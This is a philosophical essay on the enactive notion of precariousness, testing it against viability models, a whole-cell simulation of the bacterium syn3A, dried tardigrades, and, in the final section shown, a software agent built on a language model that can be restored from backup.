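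$$\mathcal{A} = \{x \in \mathcal{V} : \text{for all } t \ge 0,\; \phi_t(x) \notin \mathcal{G}\}$$

$$\mathcal{T} = \{x \in \mathcal{V} : \text{for exactly one } t > 0,\; \phi_t(x) \in \mathcal{G}\}$$

An organism in an asymptotically viable state (𝒜) never dies, while one in a transiently viable state (𝒯) will die at some definite time. The cell that swims from a food level of 1.0 to safety is in 𝒜 from the beginning, because McShaffrey and Beer classify a state by what will happen to the organism. Barandiaran and Egbert would place the cell in the precarious region until it reaches safety, because they consider what would happen if the food level stayed the same.

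McShaffrey and Beer show why a cell heading back to health can still die. Suppose a hypothetical starved cell's internal pressure has dropped. When food returns, the pressure rises past normal by 73% of the original shortfall, then settles after a few smaller swings. The cell bursts if the pressure goes more than 1 unit above normal. If it starts 1.3 units below normal, it peaks at 0.95 above and survives. If it starts 1.5 units below, it would peak at 1.1 above, so it bursts.

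The dividing line passes through a shortfall of 1.37. From that starting point, the pressure just reaches the limit and then turns back. McShaffrey and Beer find such lines by taking the point where the system just touches the edge of its viability region and tracing its path backwards in time. They call the result a mortality manifold, and show that it separates states that lead to recovery from those that lead to death before the system can recover.

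This division has no degrees. A cell with a second to live and one with a century are both in 𝒯. So is every organism that will die of old age, if the model includes ageing. McShaffrey and Beer distinguish dying, a process that takes time during life, from death, the moment the organism crosses the edge. States within 𝒯 can be ranked by the time left before death. McShaffrey and Beer also call a state robust if all sufficiently similar states share its fate. The similarity required would give a scale of tolerance, but they use robustness only as a yes-or-no condition.

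They can give an exact time of death because the modeller supplies the limits. Eran Agmon and colleagues tried to avoid supplying them in a model protocell they published in 2016. Chemicals react and spread through a simulated space, and under some conditions they form a blob in which metabolism and membrane build each other. The blob can fall apart, and its limits follow from its chemistry, as a glider's follow from Conway's rules. The team disturbed the protocell repeatedly and mapped the forms it took as a network of possible life histories. They defined viability as the expected lifespan from a given starting form, and robustness as the tendency to keep that form when disturbed. A protocell could therefore have low robustness and still live long, by changing into another form that survives.

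A living cell's remaining lifespan is difficult to measure directly, since doing so usually means waiting for the cell to die. Egbert and Pérez-Mercader (2018), in *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators*, therefore also consider indicators, which are measurable quantities that vary with viability and help to predict it. They use information theory to assess how good an indicator is. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, [A] alone would be a poor indicator, because a cell with [A] at 4 is stable when the food is 1.1 but will die if the food stays at 1.0.

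In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a measure that does not require a line between life and death. They score a system by how predictable its state will be after a given time. A system certain to be in one particular state gets the top score of 0, and one equally likely to be in any of eight states gets −3 bits. A living cell scores well because it keeps itself within a narrow range of states. A stone also scores well, though it does nothing to maintain its state. The measure can therefore track how well order lasts, but a high score does not show that a system is precarious.

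### Can a process depend on its network only partly?

These models suggest a compromise: dependence on the network is all or nothing, and only its urgency has degrees. This fits the starving cells in the table, which all depend on A in the same way but have different amounts of time left. It also allows for Varela's minor and major breakdowns without implying that some living things are more alive than others.

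Partial dependence is the hardest case for the compromise. Many processes would slow down without the network but would not stop. This is normal in chemistry, because an enzyme speeds up a reaction that can happen without it. The size of the slowdown varies widely. One reaction that cells use to make building blocks for RNA would have a half-life of about 78 million years without its enzyme. Carbon dioxide reacts with water in seconds even without help, although an enzyme in red blood cells makes the reaction far faster.

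If "stop" means that the rate falls to exactly zero, hardly any reaction in a cell depends on the network. A defender of the compromise needs a less demanding standard, such as counting a reaction as stopped when it is too slow for the network's needs. Blood passes through the small vessels of the lungs in about a second, so a reaction that takes several seconds without the enzyme is nearly useless there. An organism with minutes to spare might manage without the enzyme, and in that network the same slowdown would not count as stopping.

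In Barandiaran and Egbert's equation, the rate at which A forms without the network can determine whether a cell recovers after losing all its A. Suppose a little A also forms spontaneously from other chemicals, even when no A is present. Removing all the A would then slow its production without stopping it. With food at 1.4, a spontaneous rate of 0.2 lets [A] recover only to about 0.24, roughly 3% of its healthy level, so a trace of the chemistry continues after the cell dies. If the rate is above about 0.39, [A] returns to its healthy level, and the network re-forms as convection cells do after stirring. This critical rate is about 5% of the rate at which a healthy cell replaces its A, so a process that slows by nearly 95% without the network may still be able to restart the network.

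The answer is sharp because the model has a tipping point. Without one, the network might weaken steadily as a process slowed, and any line between slowing and stopping would be arbitrary. Barandiaran's term "subfunctional", from a separate paper on malfunction, fits such cases. An operation is subfunctional if it pushes the system in the right direction but too slowly. He distinguishes this from malfunction, in which the operation doesn't push in the right direction, and from having no effect. It is clear what counts as too slow if the organism would die at that rate, but less clear if it would live on in a weaker state.

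Many processes in the minimal cell are of this second kind, since its quasi-essential genes only affect how fast it grows. But a cell that can lose any one of these genes might die if it lost several together. It would then depend on the group without depending on any one member, and no single arrow in a diagram of enabling relations would show this. To keep dependence all or nothing, the enactive definition would have to allow a group of processes to enable something that none of them enables alone.

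## A cell simulated on a computer

Barandiaran and Egbert modeled a starving cell with a single equation and two ingredients. Researchers at the University of Illinois have simulated almost everything known about the minimal bacterium syn3A, from birth to division. The simulated molecules break down and the simulated cell makes new ones, so if any program is precarious, this simulation should be a good candidate.

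People who disagree about whether a simulated cell is precarious are often answering different questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the cell is precarious in the model, meaning that its simulated processes would run down without the rest of the simulated network. The second is whether it is precarious as a physical process, meaning that something in the computer would run down without the simulated cell. The third is whether it has the kind of precariousness that enactivists care about most, which gives a system a stake in what happens to it.

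### What the program computes

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulate syn3A in three spatial dimensions over its whole cell cycle. The program covers metabolism, the copying and reading of genes, growth, and division into two daughters. These processes affect one another: for example, chromosome copying speeds up or slows down with the supply of DNA building blocks from metabolism, and the cell grows as the program inserts new lipids and proteins into its membrane. The simulation also includes randomness, so no two runs are alike and the two daughters of one cell can differ.

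The simulation averages the dynamics of individual molecules and does not follow individual atoms, as Yates (2026) explains in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. Even so, simulating one 105-minute cell cycle took six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), one of which handled only the chromosome. The simulation therefore ran about 82 times more slowly than the real cell cycle. ScienceBlog reports that the main analysis covered 50 cell cycles and used about 15,000 GPU-hours.

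An earlier model of a related bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, ran at roughly the speed of the living cell. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that it needed ten hours on 128 processor cores to simulate one division. It did so by splitting the cell into 28 modules and solving each separately for a second of simulated time before combining the results.

The syn3A simulation is accurate in the respects the team could check. Its average cell cycle is within two minutes of the real cell's, and Thornburg and colleagues report that it also reproduces the measured half-lives of mRNA and the number of ribosomes. The program simulates the machinery that cuts up mRNA. When an mRNA molecule meets this machinery, the program may delete it, and the simulated cell then has to make another.

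### The removal test inside the model

Suppose we switch off the simulated metabolism but leave the simulated broth full of sugar. In Thornburg and colleagues' 2022 version, imbalances that arose during a run slowed the production of both mRNA and protein. A complete loss of ATP should therefore stop the simulated ribosomes, as it would in the bacterium. Protein production, like most of what the simulated cell does, depends on the simulated metabolism.

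Someone who thinks precariousness is relative to a level would test a simulated ribosome in its simulated surroundings. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the ribosome would run down in the laboratory, because it isn't in the laboratory. The glider fits this view, since it can break up into a grid that is not a physical medium.

The simulated syn3A fits it less well. Its modellers assumed from the start that the cell exists, as whole-cell modellers do, and McShaffrey and colleagues note that models of a single isolated cell usually have no condition for the cell's death. If the simulated metabolism failed permanently, the cell would probably stall, with its surface intact around chemicals that had stopped reacting. A real membrane would eventually break down, but a simulated one does so only if somebody has included the processes that would break it down.

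The simulated mRNA has a similar problem. In water, an mRNA molecule slowly breaks down even if no enzyme attacks it. If only the cell's enzymes can destroy mRNA in a model, a simulated molecule will last forever without them. The model could match mRNA's half-life in a working cell exactly and still be wrong about how long it lasts without the cell. The measurements that the syn3A simulation recovers, such as the doubling time and the ribosome count, all describe working cells, so they are hardly any evidence that the simulated cell would fall apart like syn3A, though they are good evidence that it lives like syn3A.

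So many processes in the model are precarious, but the individual mostly is not. Oddly, the individual is more precarious in cruder models. Agmon's simulated protocell, for example, has only a handful of chemicals but can fall apart. The difference comes from what the modellers hardwired, and they could in principle hardwire less. On this point, Estrada's *Conscious Enactive Computation* (2018) cites Matteo Mossio and colleagues, who expressed closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language for defining functions, and saw no obstacle in principle to simulating it.

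### Charge leaking from memory

The computer's working memory does run down without upkeep. GPUs keep most of their working data in dynamic memory, which stores each bit, a 1 or a 0, as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it. In ordinary memory chips, it reads every row of capacitors at least once every 64 milliseconds and writes the same values back at full strength. In 2008 a team led from Princeton found that chips lost their data within seconds to minutes of losing power, and much more slowly if they were chilled first.

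A simulated mRNA molecule with a half-life of one minute in simulated time has a half-life of about 82 minutes in real time, because the simulation runs slowly. In those 82 minutes, the computer refreshes the memory that records the molecule about 77,000 times. The physical record of a simulated cell therefore needs constant upkeep, which sounds much like a cell rebuilding itself.

But the leaking charge and the simulated decay are unrelated. Suppose the program stores a count of 200 mRNA molecules in eight bits. In some parts of a typical chip a charged capacitor stands for 1, and in other parts it stands for 0. If refreshing stopped, the count would fall to 0 in the first case and rise to 255 in the second, so physical decay could give the simulated cell more mRNA. When the simulated cell dies and the count reaches 0, the computer still has to refresh the bits that store the 0, just as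 it did when they stored 200.

The simulated cell helps refresh the memory a little, by accident. Reading or writing a row of memory also recharges it, so the program refreshes the rows it uses. The Apple II, a home computer from 1977, relied on this effect to keep its data from fading, using the circuit that read the memory to draw the screen. In the syn3A simulation, however, the recharging depends on the program visiting a row, and the program would keep visiting it even if every simulated ribosome had stopped. The memory controller, the circuit that schedules refreshing, works the same way whatever the bits represent.

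In the removal test, stopping the refreshing erases the record of the cell, but removing the simulated cell, by setting all its molecule counts to zero, does not stop the refreshing. As in the desk fan, dependence runs one way. The simulated cell depends on the refreshing, which depends on the power supply. The computer contains a process that decays and another that prevents the decay, but the simulated cell does nothing to sustain the second, so as a physical process it is not precarious in the enactive sense.

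This depends on how engineers build computers, and they could build one differently. A memory controller could refresh the simulation's memory only while the simulated cell has enough ATP. If the simulated metabolism failed, refreshing would stop and the record of the cell would fade within minutes. The pattern of charge and the refreshing would then depend on each other. This loop would be physical, and it would pass the removal test at least as well as the grid control centre did. Even if such a machine had other faults, it would be hard to say that software can never take part in a precarious network.

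### Energy and a body

The philosopher Margaret Boden thought the missing ingredient was metabolism. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), she separated three senses of the word. In the weakest, something metabolises if it needs energy to exist, and a program qualifies because the computer running it needs electricity. A stronger sense requires the thing to have its own supply of energy for its activities, as a robot with a battery might. The strongest requires it to use and allocate energy to build and maintain its own body. Boden held that the strongest sense excludes robots unless they have something like a biochemistry, and that purely virtual creatures fail both of the stronger conditions. If life requires either one, no creature that exists only in a computer is alive.

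The syn3A simulation illustrates her point well because its energy budget is so detailed. The program tracks the cell's metabolism closely enough for a shortage to slow the simulated machinery, but this doesn't affect how much electricity the computer uses. If each GPU drew 300 watts, one simulated cycle used about 86 kilowatt-hours. At its estimated rate of ATP production, a real syn3A cell uses more than ten billion billion times less energy in the same cycle. The size of the gap matters less than the lack of any link between the two amounts. Whether the simulated cell wastes or saves ATP has no effect on how much power is available to the computer.

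Boden's conclusion depends partly on her choice to count something as metabolism only if it involves real energy and a real body. A defender of simulated life could object that, within the model, simulated ATP does everything ATP should do. But Boden's choice isn't arbitrary. Biologists introduced the concept of metabolism to explain how organisms build themselves out of matter, and a program that builds nothing out of matter lacks the process they wanted to explain.

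Nave's contrast between cells and control centres leads to the same verdict, this time because of the hardware. A GPU's transistors and wires, like the control centre's, stay intact when the power goes off, and only the pattern of charge is lost. The rewired memory controller would not satisfy her either, because if the simulated cell failed, the chip would be undamaged and could run something else. In a failing bacterium, the enzymes and membrane that carry on the activity would themselves be breaking down.

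One could object that Nave is looking at the wrong parts. The simulated cell's own parts are its simulated enzymes, and these do disappear. The transistors are more like a bacterium's carbon atoms, which also survive its death undamaged and become part of something else. This comparison has some merit, but a bacterium has to assemble its carbon atoms into enzymes, whereas the simulated cell's transistors are already assembled into a working computer. Most of the machinery that keeps the simulation going remains after the simulated enzymes disappear.

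### Can a functional description include decay?

Di Paolo makes a more ambitious argument, against functionalism in general. The causal roles that functionalists care about, such as speeding up a reaction or keeping molecules in, depend on positive properties of a system's parts. Di Paolo argues that precariousness is instead the impermanence of all the properties the system relies on. His thought seems to be that describing a system by its functions means assuming that whatever fills a role will keep filling it, which leaves out the impermanence the organism has to struggle against.

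He adds that the form of the struggle depends on the material. Syn3A's enzyme for destroying faulty DNA building blocks, for example, is useful only because those building blocks suffer a particular kind of chemical damage. A cell made of something else would need different defences. The imaginary memory controller lacks this connection. Its simulated cell turns sugar into ATP, which has nothing to do with how charge leaks from a capacitor, so a program playing chess against itself could control the refreshing just as well.

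A functionalist can argue that the description can include decay. Functionalists usually define a state by its causes, its effects, and the states that follow it. "Half of these molecules will be gone in 25 hours unless something replaces them" fits that pattern, and the half-life formula makes it exact. The syn3A simulation describes the loss and replacement of mRNA in this way.

Di Paolo could give two answers, but neither seems strong enough. The first is that a description of this kind covers only the failures somebody has listed, while a real enzyme can misfold, stick to its neighbours, react with oxygen or go wrong in some way nobody has noticed. But a more detailed description could list more failures. The second is that the rule that makes simulated molecules decay never decays itself. But the laws of chemistry that make real enzymes decay don't wear out either.

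The functionalist still hasn't shown that the simulated cell is precarious, because simulating decay is different from decaying. If the description of a cell includes the fact that its material parts break down unless the cell rebuilds them, then it is true only of systems whose material parts do that. It isn't true of the GPUs running syn3A. A functionalist can accept this and still hold that a cell need not be made of carbon, because any material that decayed and got rebuilt in the right pattern would do. Di Paolo's argument therefore seems to work better against simulated life than against functionalism, which was his target.

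Some critics of computational accounts focus more on the fixed list of possibilities. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) contrast the "large world" of an organism, full of ambiguous and unforeseen situations, with the "small world" of an algorithm, where the rules define every problem in advance. They conclude that algorithms can only mimic agency. Nave likewise argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways an organism might come to behave, so no fixed set of equations describes it fully.

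For example, an unfamiliar poison added to the broth might kill a real syn3A cell by blocking an enzyme whose function nobody knows. The poison would have no effect on the simulated cell until a programmer specified one. This hardly matters over a single cell cycle with ordinary food and no surprises. But over thousands of generations, a real lineage could evolve an enzyme for a reaction that is missing from the program, and the simulation would then be wrong. This is an argument about novelty, however, and a system such as a flame can be precarious without being able to do anything new.

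### Villalobos and the Turing machine

Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst defended computing machines from within the enactive tradition in 2018. Enactivists often say that organisms are closed but computers are open, because a computer takes in symbols at one end and puts out symbols at the other. Their reply, as Estrada sets it out, concerns the machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, which has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes on the tape, and a program that controls the head. Villalobos and Dewhurst point out that the head later reads what it has written, so what it did before affects what it does next. They compare this to the continuing loop in which a thermostat and the temperature of a house affect each other. They argue that, by Maturana's 1988 standard, such a machine determines itself.

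Estrada thinks this kind of closure is too weak, because thermostats and houses don't build themselves. He borrows a distinction from Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke between behavioural autonomy, which a dishwasher on a timer has, and the constitutive autonomy of organisms, which produce their own parts. He thinks the Turing machine has only behavioural autonomy.

The removal test exposes a further gap, because the marks on a Turing machine's tape stay there when the head is removed. Turing had no reason to give his machine a tape that faded, and Villalobos and Dewhurst's loop, as Estrada reports it, doesn't require one. They make a good case that a computer can be closed, but Bittorio also qualifies if closure is the only requirement. A tape made of leaking capacitors would fade, but something outside the loop would refresh it, as in the GPUs.

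Estrada suggests looking for loops among a system's states instead of its parts. Water that freezes and thaws returns to its earlier state, and an animal whose temperature rises and then falls does roughly the same. He calls this a closed path through state space and considers it more fundamental than the closure that enactivists talk about, since both organisms and computers can have it.

Closed paths are very common, however. Any machine with a finite memory, fixed rules and no input must eventually repeat a state, because it runs out of new ones, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever. Bittorio does this, and so does a digital clock. The simulated syn3A cell, which is much more like an organism than a clock is, grows and divides without returning to its starting state. We may learn something about stability from closed paths, but we learn little about whether a system would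 fall apart without its own activity.

### Does the simulated cell have anything to lose?

A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculation is a calculation, and a game of chess between two programs is a game of chess. People who doubt that a simulation could have a stake often cite the storm, but that example doesn't settle whether having a stake is more like being wet or more like playing chess. Di Paolo, Boden and Nave all have reasons to say it is like being wet, because they think living things matter to themselves through the work of keeping a material body together. Someone who thinks that organisation is enough for having a stake will say it is like playing chess.

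No experiment on the simulation would settle this, because both sides can agree about everything the program and the computer do. But the simulated syn3A does badly by either standard. If having a stake requires material self-maintenance, the simulated cell has no stake, because it takes no organised part in maintaining the computer. If it depends on organisation, what matters is the organisation the model actually contains, and the modellers took the cell's existence for granted. If its metabolism stops, its processes stop too, but there may be no moment at which the individual ceases to exist.

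Another difficulty is that even the living Syn3A cell can do little to adapt when things go wrong, because it has kept very few of the proteins that bacteria use to regulate their genes. A faithful simulation will be just as limited. A model like Agmon's protocell would be a more promising place to start for someone who believes that a simulated individual could have a stake. It has far less biological detail, but its boundary can dissolve and it has some means of responding before that happens.

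## A dried tardigrade

Some animals can stop with their parts still in place, much as the simulated syn3A would if its metabolism failed. A tardigrade is an eight-legged animal, usually less than a millimetre long, that lives in the film of water on moss, lichen and soil. When that film evaporates, the tardigrade loses about 97% of its own water and stops moving. It can stay dry for years, and it may be crawling again within minutes of getting wet.

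Biologists call this state cryptobiosis, or hidden life. David Keilin coined the term in 1959 for organisms whose metabolism "becomes hardly measurable, or comes reversibly to a standstill". The distinction matters here because a network that has stopped is not maintaining itself, though one that runs very slowly may be.

Clegg (2001), in *Cryptobiosis*, recounts how two French biologists, Pouchet and Doyère, took their disagreement to the Biological Society of France in 1859. Pouchet held that no organism could come back to life once all its life processes had stopped, and Doyère held that some could. A commission of seven scientists wrote a 60,000-word report that leaned towards Doyère but took no firm position.

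### How a tardigrade dries

As it dries, a tardigrade shortens its body, pulls in its legs and becomes a barrel shape called a tun, about a third of its former size. *Desiccation Tolerance in the Tardigrade Richtersius coronifer* attributes these changes to the animal's muscles. The tardigrade therefore has to do work to enter the dried state, in which it does none, and this takes time. Roszkowska, Gołdyn and colleagues (2023), in *How long can tardigrades survive in the anhydrobiotic state?*, dried tardigrades over 72 hours so that the animals could form proper tuns.

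Drying normally wrecks a cell, because proteins and membranes keep their shape partly through contact with water. *A characterization of tardigrade energetics from oxygen microgradients in relation to temperature* (Haldrup, 2018) lists the molecules that biologists think prevent this damage. Trehalose, a sugar, can take the place of the lost water, although some tardigrades seem to have little or none of it. Certain loosely folded proteins wrap around other proteins and harden into a glass. Other molecules protect membranes, help damaged proteins refold, or neutralise reactive forms of oxygen.

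Clegg points out that the mechanisms that preserve the cell's structure also prevent the cell from functioning. Molecules in the glass can hardly move, so enzymes cannot reach what they act on. This also protects the cell, because enzymes working without control for years would destroy it.

### Has metabolism stopped?

Haldrup measured the oxygen that single tardigrades took from the water in a tiny glass chamber. Active animals of one species used 10.8 nanomoles per milligram of body weight per hour at 22 °C, and dead ones appeared to use 0.21. That background, about 2% of the active rate, would hide a very slow metabolism.

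A more sensitive method is to give an animal radioactively labelled glucose and look for labelled carbon dioxide. The zoologist David Wharton, whom Gilmore quotes in *What it is to die*, reports that this can detect metabolism at 0.01% of the normal rate, and that it detects none in dried nematodes (roundworms). If a dried tardigrade's metabolism continued at that limit for 20 years, the animal would do less metabolic work than an active one does in 18 hours.

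Clegg also argues on theoretical grounds that metabolism stops. Enzymes need water around them, and he calculates that about 0.1 grams of water per gram of dry matter is too little to surround a cell's proteins. Whether a tardigrade gets that dry depends on the measurement used. If an active animal is 85% water and loses 97% of it, about 0.17 grams per gram remain, which is more than Clegg's figure. *The Physical, Chemical and Physiological Limits of Life* puts the water content of a dried tardigrade as low as 1–3% of its weight, well below Clegg's figure. Biologists still describe the state differently. *An experimental study on tolerance to hypoxia in tardigrades* states that metabolism "necessarily ceases", whereas *Antioxidant Defense in the Toughest Animals on the Earth* states that it slows to a "near-undetectable rate".

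Some chemical reactions continue in a dried tardigrade, since molecules react at room temperature whether or not a cell is functioning. Clegg reserves "metabolism" for reactions that the cell controls and coordinates, and that capture energy for tasks such as building molecules. By that standard, a thoroughly dried tardigrade has no metabolism, which in enactive terms means that its remaining processes don't form a network.

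### How long a dry animal lasts

Roszkowska and colleagues tested five populations from four species. They kept the tuns on filter paper at 20 °C, and added water to a different group of 70 animals after each storage time. The percentages below leave out animals that were damaged or had not formed proper tuns:

| Survival after | 0 days | 60 days | 120 days | 240 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
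| *Echiniscus testudo*, national park | 100% | 87% | 84% | 6% |
| *Echiniscus testudo*, city | 94% | 94% | 76% | 1% |
| *Pseudohexapodibius degenerans* | 99% | 93% | 58% | 1% |
| *Macrobiotus pseudohufelandi* | 99% | 95% | 97% | 38% |
| *Paramacrobiotus experimentalis* | 100% | 67% | 86% | 43% |

The few survivors in the first three rows at 240 days moved a little but never became fully active. Recovery also took longer after long storage. In *Paramacrobiotus*, the first animal became fully active after 18 minutes in the freshly dried group and after more than seven hours in the group stored for 240 days. Roszkowska and colleagues suggest that animals stored for longer have more damage to repair.

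The shape of the decline supports them. If a dry animal had the same chance of dying every day, a population that fell to 84% in 120 days would be at about 71% after 240, but the national-park population was at 6%. Damage may build up from the start and become fatal only when it exceeds what the revived animal can repair.

Dried tardigrades have very different lifetimes under other conditions. Roszkowska and colleagues cite a report of *Echiniscus testudo* reviving after about 20 years in a dried sample, but almost all of their own were dead within 240 days. They suspect the filter paper was the cause. In another experiment, biologists stored tardigrades in dry lichen for 1,604 days, and survival fell to almost nothing, from 91% in one group and 72% in another. Two other species showed no significant decline over 240 days.

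Freezing can preserve an organism for much longer. In 2023 biologists described a nematode they had revived from Siberian permafrost. Plant material from the same deposit was about 46,000 years old. Nobody knows how many worms froze there, so the survival rate is unknown. But if the worm really was that old, its metabolism must have run far below Wharton's limit. At 0.01% of the normal rate, it would have used as much energy as in 4.6 years of active life, without food, and worms of this kind normally live for weeks.

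Fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, where almost no chemistry happens. Clinics commonly report that more than nine in ten embryos survive thawing, and in 2025 a boy was born from an embryo frozen in 1994.

Restarting is also more than the return of chemical activity. Haldrup measured the oxygen use of ten tardigrade tuns after adding water. In the two animals that revived, it rose to about twice the normal rate for less than an hour, fell over several hours, and then stayed at about half the normal rate for more than a day. The eight that died went through the same three phases. Some of their oxygen may have gone into uncontrolled reactions, but renewed oxygen use still shouldn't be taken as proof that the network has restarted.

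### Alive, dead or neither

The philosopher Gilmore calls this difficulty the paradox of cryptobiosis. A dried tardigrade does not seem to be alive, because it isn't doing anything that living things do, but it does not seem to be dead either, because it is undamaged and will soon be active. Most people assume that an organism must be one or the other. Some philosophers classify a dried tardigrade as alive and at least one as dead, but Gilmore agrees with those who say it is neither.

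Gilmore argues that a dried tardigrade is not alive because being alive means living, and living is like digesting or breathing, which an animal does only while the process is going on. His opponents think the capacity to resume is enough for being alive. Gilmore instead uses that capacity to explain death, saying that an organism dies when it can no longer carry out its vital processes. He imagines a frozen bacterium that is not alive, on his view, but could resume living if thawed. Its chromosome and ribosomes then break up while it is still frozen. Nothing visible changes, but thawing would now lead only to decay, so he holds that the bacterium died in the freezer.

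Clegg accepts three states: alive, dead and cryptobiotic. Because activity can stop and return while the structure remains, he infers that structure is more fundamental to living systems than activity, which conflicts with enactivism. Lemke (2022), in *Conceptualising Suspended Life*, objects by contrast that the notion of cryptobiosis leaves out the processes and relations involved in life without metabolism.

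The dispute matters particularly to enactivists because they define an autonomous system by its processes, and neither version of their definition addresses a network of processes that has paused. Jonas holds that an organism must always take in new matter, which doesn't obviously allow for an animal that takes in none for 20 years.

### Not precarious until it revives

The removal test starts with a list of running processes. In a dried tardigrade, oxygen may be slowly damaging molecules, but nothing is making ATP, reading genes or repairing membranes. No network is running, so there is nothing to remove, as with the wine glass. Read literally, the enactive definition implies that the dried animal is not a precarious system and becomes one again when it gets wet.

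This is the simplest answer, and it fits Gilmore's view that the tun is not alive. But it has two problems. First, enactivists use precariousness to explain why things can go badly for an organism, and things can go badly for a tun. Roszkowska and colleagues report that in one species, survival fell drastically when tuns were kept above 55 °C. An enactivist could say that the heat is bad for the animal because of the life it would have resumed. That seems right, but it makes the harm depend on a network that isn't running when the harm occurs.

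The other problem is identity. If the running network is the individual, one tardigrade ends when it dries and another begins when it gets wet again. Beer and colleagues faced a similar choice between one individual and two with a block in the Game of Life that loses a square and regains it. It is hard to believe that the tardigrade becomes a new individual, because the revived animal has the same body and lives on the same reserves, which shrink with each round of drying, as Haldrup notes.

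### Precarious, but very slowly

The tun would still be precarious on a timescale of months or years if its metabolism were continuing slowly. A hibernating mammal may run at a few percent of its normal metabolic rate, but its cells still make ATP and repair themselves, so it passes the removal test. Nobody has found comparable upkeep in a thoroughly dried animal.

The falling survival rates seem to offer better support, but they show only that a tun has a limited shelf life, not that it is precarious at a slower speed. A photograph also fades in a drawer, and nobody would call it precarious in the enactive sense. No running network holds off the tun's decline. The glass already in place slows it, and cold slows it further, whether or not the organism has done anything to bring the cold about.

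Those survival times answer a question left over from the minimal cell, how long an organism's parts last once its activity stops, but only for dry animals. The removal test requires the surroundings to stay the same, so a fairer comparison would stop a tardigrade's metabolism and leave it in water. *An experimental study on tolerance to hypoxia in tardigrades* mentions anecdotal reports that tardigrades without oxygen become inert and may survive for a few days. The comparison is rough because some metabolism may continue in that state, but a few days in water against as much as 20 years dry suggests that most of the tun's durability comes from its special condition.

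### A precarious life with pauses in it

The remaining possibility is that precariousness belongs to the animal's whole life. Roszkowska and colleagues explain that water in moss may arrive with the morning dew and disappear as the sun rises, so drying out can be routine. While active, the tardigrade stores fuel, makes protective molecules and pulls itself into a tun, in which it survives the drought. When water returns, it repairs the damage and can prepare for the next dry spell.

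Over a tardigrade's whole life, its active periods and its dried form, the tun, depend on each other. A tun that never gets wet eventually decays, and a tardigrade that cannot form a tun dies in the first drought. Like closure of constraints, this dependence can be seen only over time.

One objection is that this gives the observer too much freedom. The grid control centre looked more like an organism when its boundary included its engineers and factories, and other machines might too if we considered a longer period. The tardigrade is a better candidate because the same animal does the building, drying and repairing.

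Gilmore imagines scientists making an atom-for-atom duplicate of a dead bacterium. The duplicate is not dead, because it never lived. A duplicate of a tun made the same way would revive in water just as the original would, although no earlier activity of its own had built it. If precariousness belongs to a life history, the original tun is a stage in a precarious life and the duplicate is at most the beginning of one, even though they have the same structure.

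I think this result is acceptable, and that the literal and life-history readings can both be right. The tun is not precarious while it is dry, and the tardigrade has a precarious life with pauses. Only the idea that the tun is precarious at a slower speed conflicts with the evidence.

### What a restart can prove

A system's ability to stop completely and start again shows only that enough of its structure survived the stop. Its processes may still need one another to keep going while it is active. A tardigrade, for example, can dry out and recover a month later, but while it is active in water, its ribosomes and its metabolism depend on each other, as syn3A's do.

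This also limits Nave's contrast between a control centre that resumes work after a blackout and a cell that falls apart without energy. The contrast is false as a claim about all organisms, since a tun survives for years without food or energy. She could limit it to stops that the system hasn't prepared for. A control centre's wiring can survive a power cut at any moment, whereas a tardigrade needs time and working muscles to stop safely. The restated contrast is sound, but it depends on how each system stops, since both can restart.

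Restarting therefore cannot settle whether a system is precarious, and it is more useful to ask what the system restarts from. A frozen embryo restarts from its own cells, although clinicians supplied the protective chemicals and keep the nitrogen topped up. The tardigrade's own muscles formed the tun, its cells made the molecules that protect it, and the revived animal repairs the damage itself. A program can be restored from a backup that something else made and kept, but the tardigrade has no such copy, so if a falling stone crushes the tun, that animal cannot start again.

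## A software agent restored from backup

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An agent that uses such a model can carry out tasks, such as writing and testing code until it works. If the computer fails halfway through, the operators can often restart the agent on another machine within minutes. Tom Froese and some other enactivists have argued that nothing so easy to restore can be precarious. To judge this claim, we need to know what an agent consists of, because a backup saves only some of it.

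### The parts of an agent

In 2026, a typical agent depends on six things:

- The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion of them, which fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.
- The working context is the text that the model is currently processing, including its instructions and the results so far.
- Saved memory consists of notes and files that the agent writes during one task and can read in another.
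- The running process is the activity itself. A control program sends the context to the model, and the model produces text. If that text requests an action, such as opening a file, the control program carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.
- The hardware is the computers on which all this happens.
- The operators are the people and companies who pay for the computers, start the agent and maintain it.

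Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, stress that the model at the centre has no memory of its own. Its weights stay fixed after training, so processing a text leaves no trace in them. The model adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, then processes the longer text to produce the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

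An agent that runs on a language model is easy to back up because the model can recompute the intermediate results it keeps for each token from the text in its context. For GPT-3, these results would take up nearly 10 gigabytes for a full context of 2,048 tokens, while the text takes up only about 8 kilobytes.

| Part | What a backup saves | What would be lost if it were gone, with no copies | Would it run down without the rest of the agent? |
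| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | All of them | The model's abilities | No |
| Working context | The text | The agent's place in its task | No |
| Saved memory | All of it | What the agent recorded from earlier tasks | No |
| Running process | The program, and sometimes its momentary state | The current run | Yes |
| Hardware | Nothing | One set of machines, which others can replace | No |
| Operators | Nothing | Payment, repairs and new tasks | No |

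Companies may keep a model's weights after they stop offering the model. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment does not cover the context or notes of any particular agent.

### The removal test on a running agent

The weights, the context and the saved notes are stored structures, so they contain no process for the removal test to examine. The files would last for years on an unused disk. The hardware doesn't depend on the agent either. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the hardware's operations as indifferent to what it is processing, and even to whether it is processing anything. The same was true of the memory that held the simulated cell.

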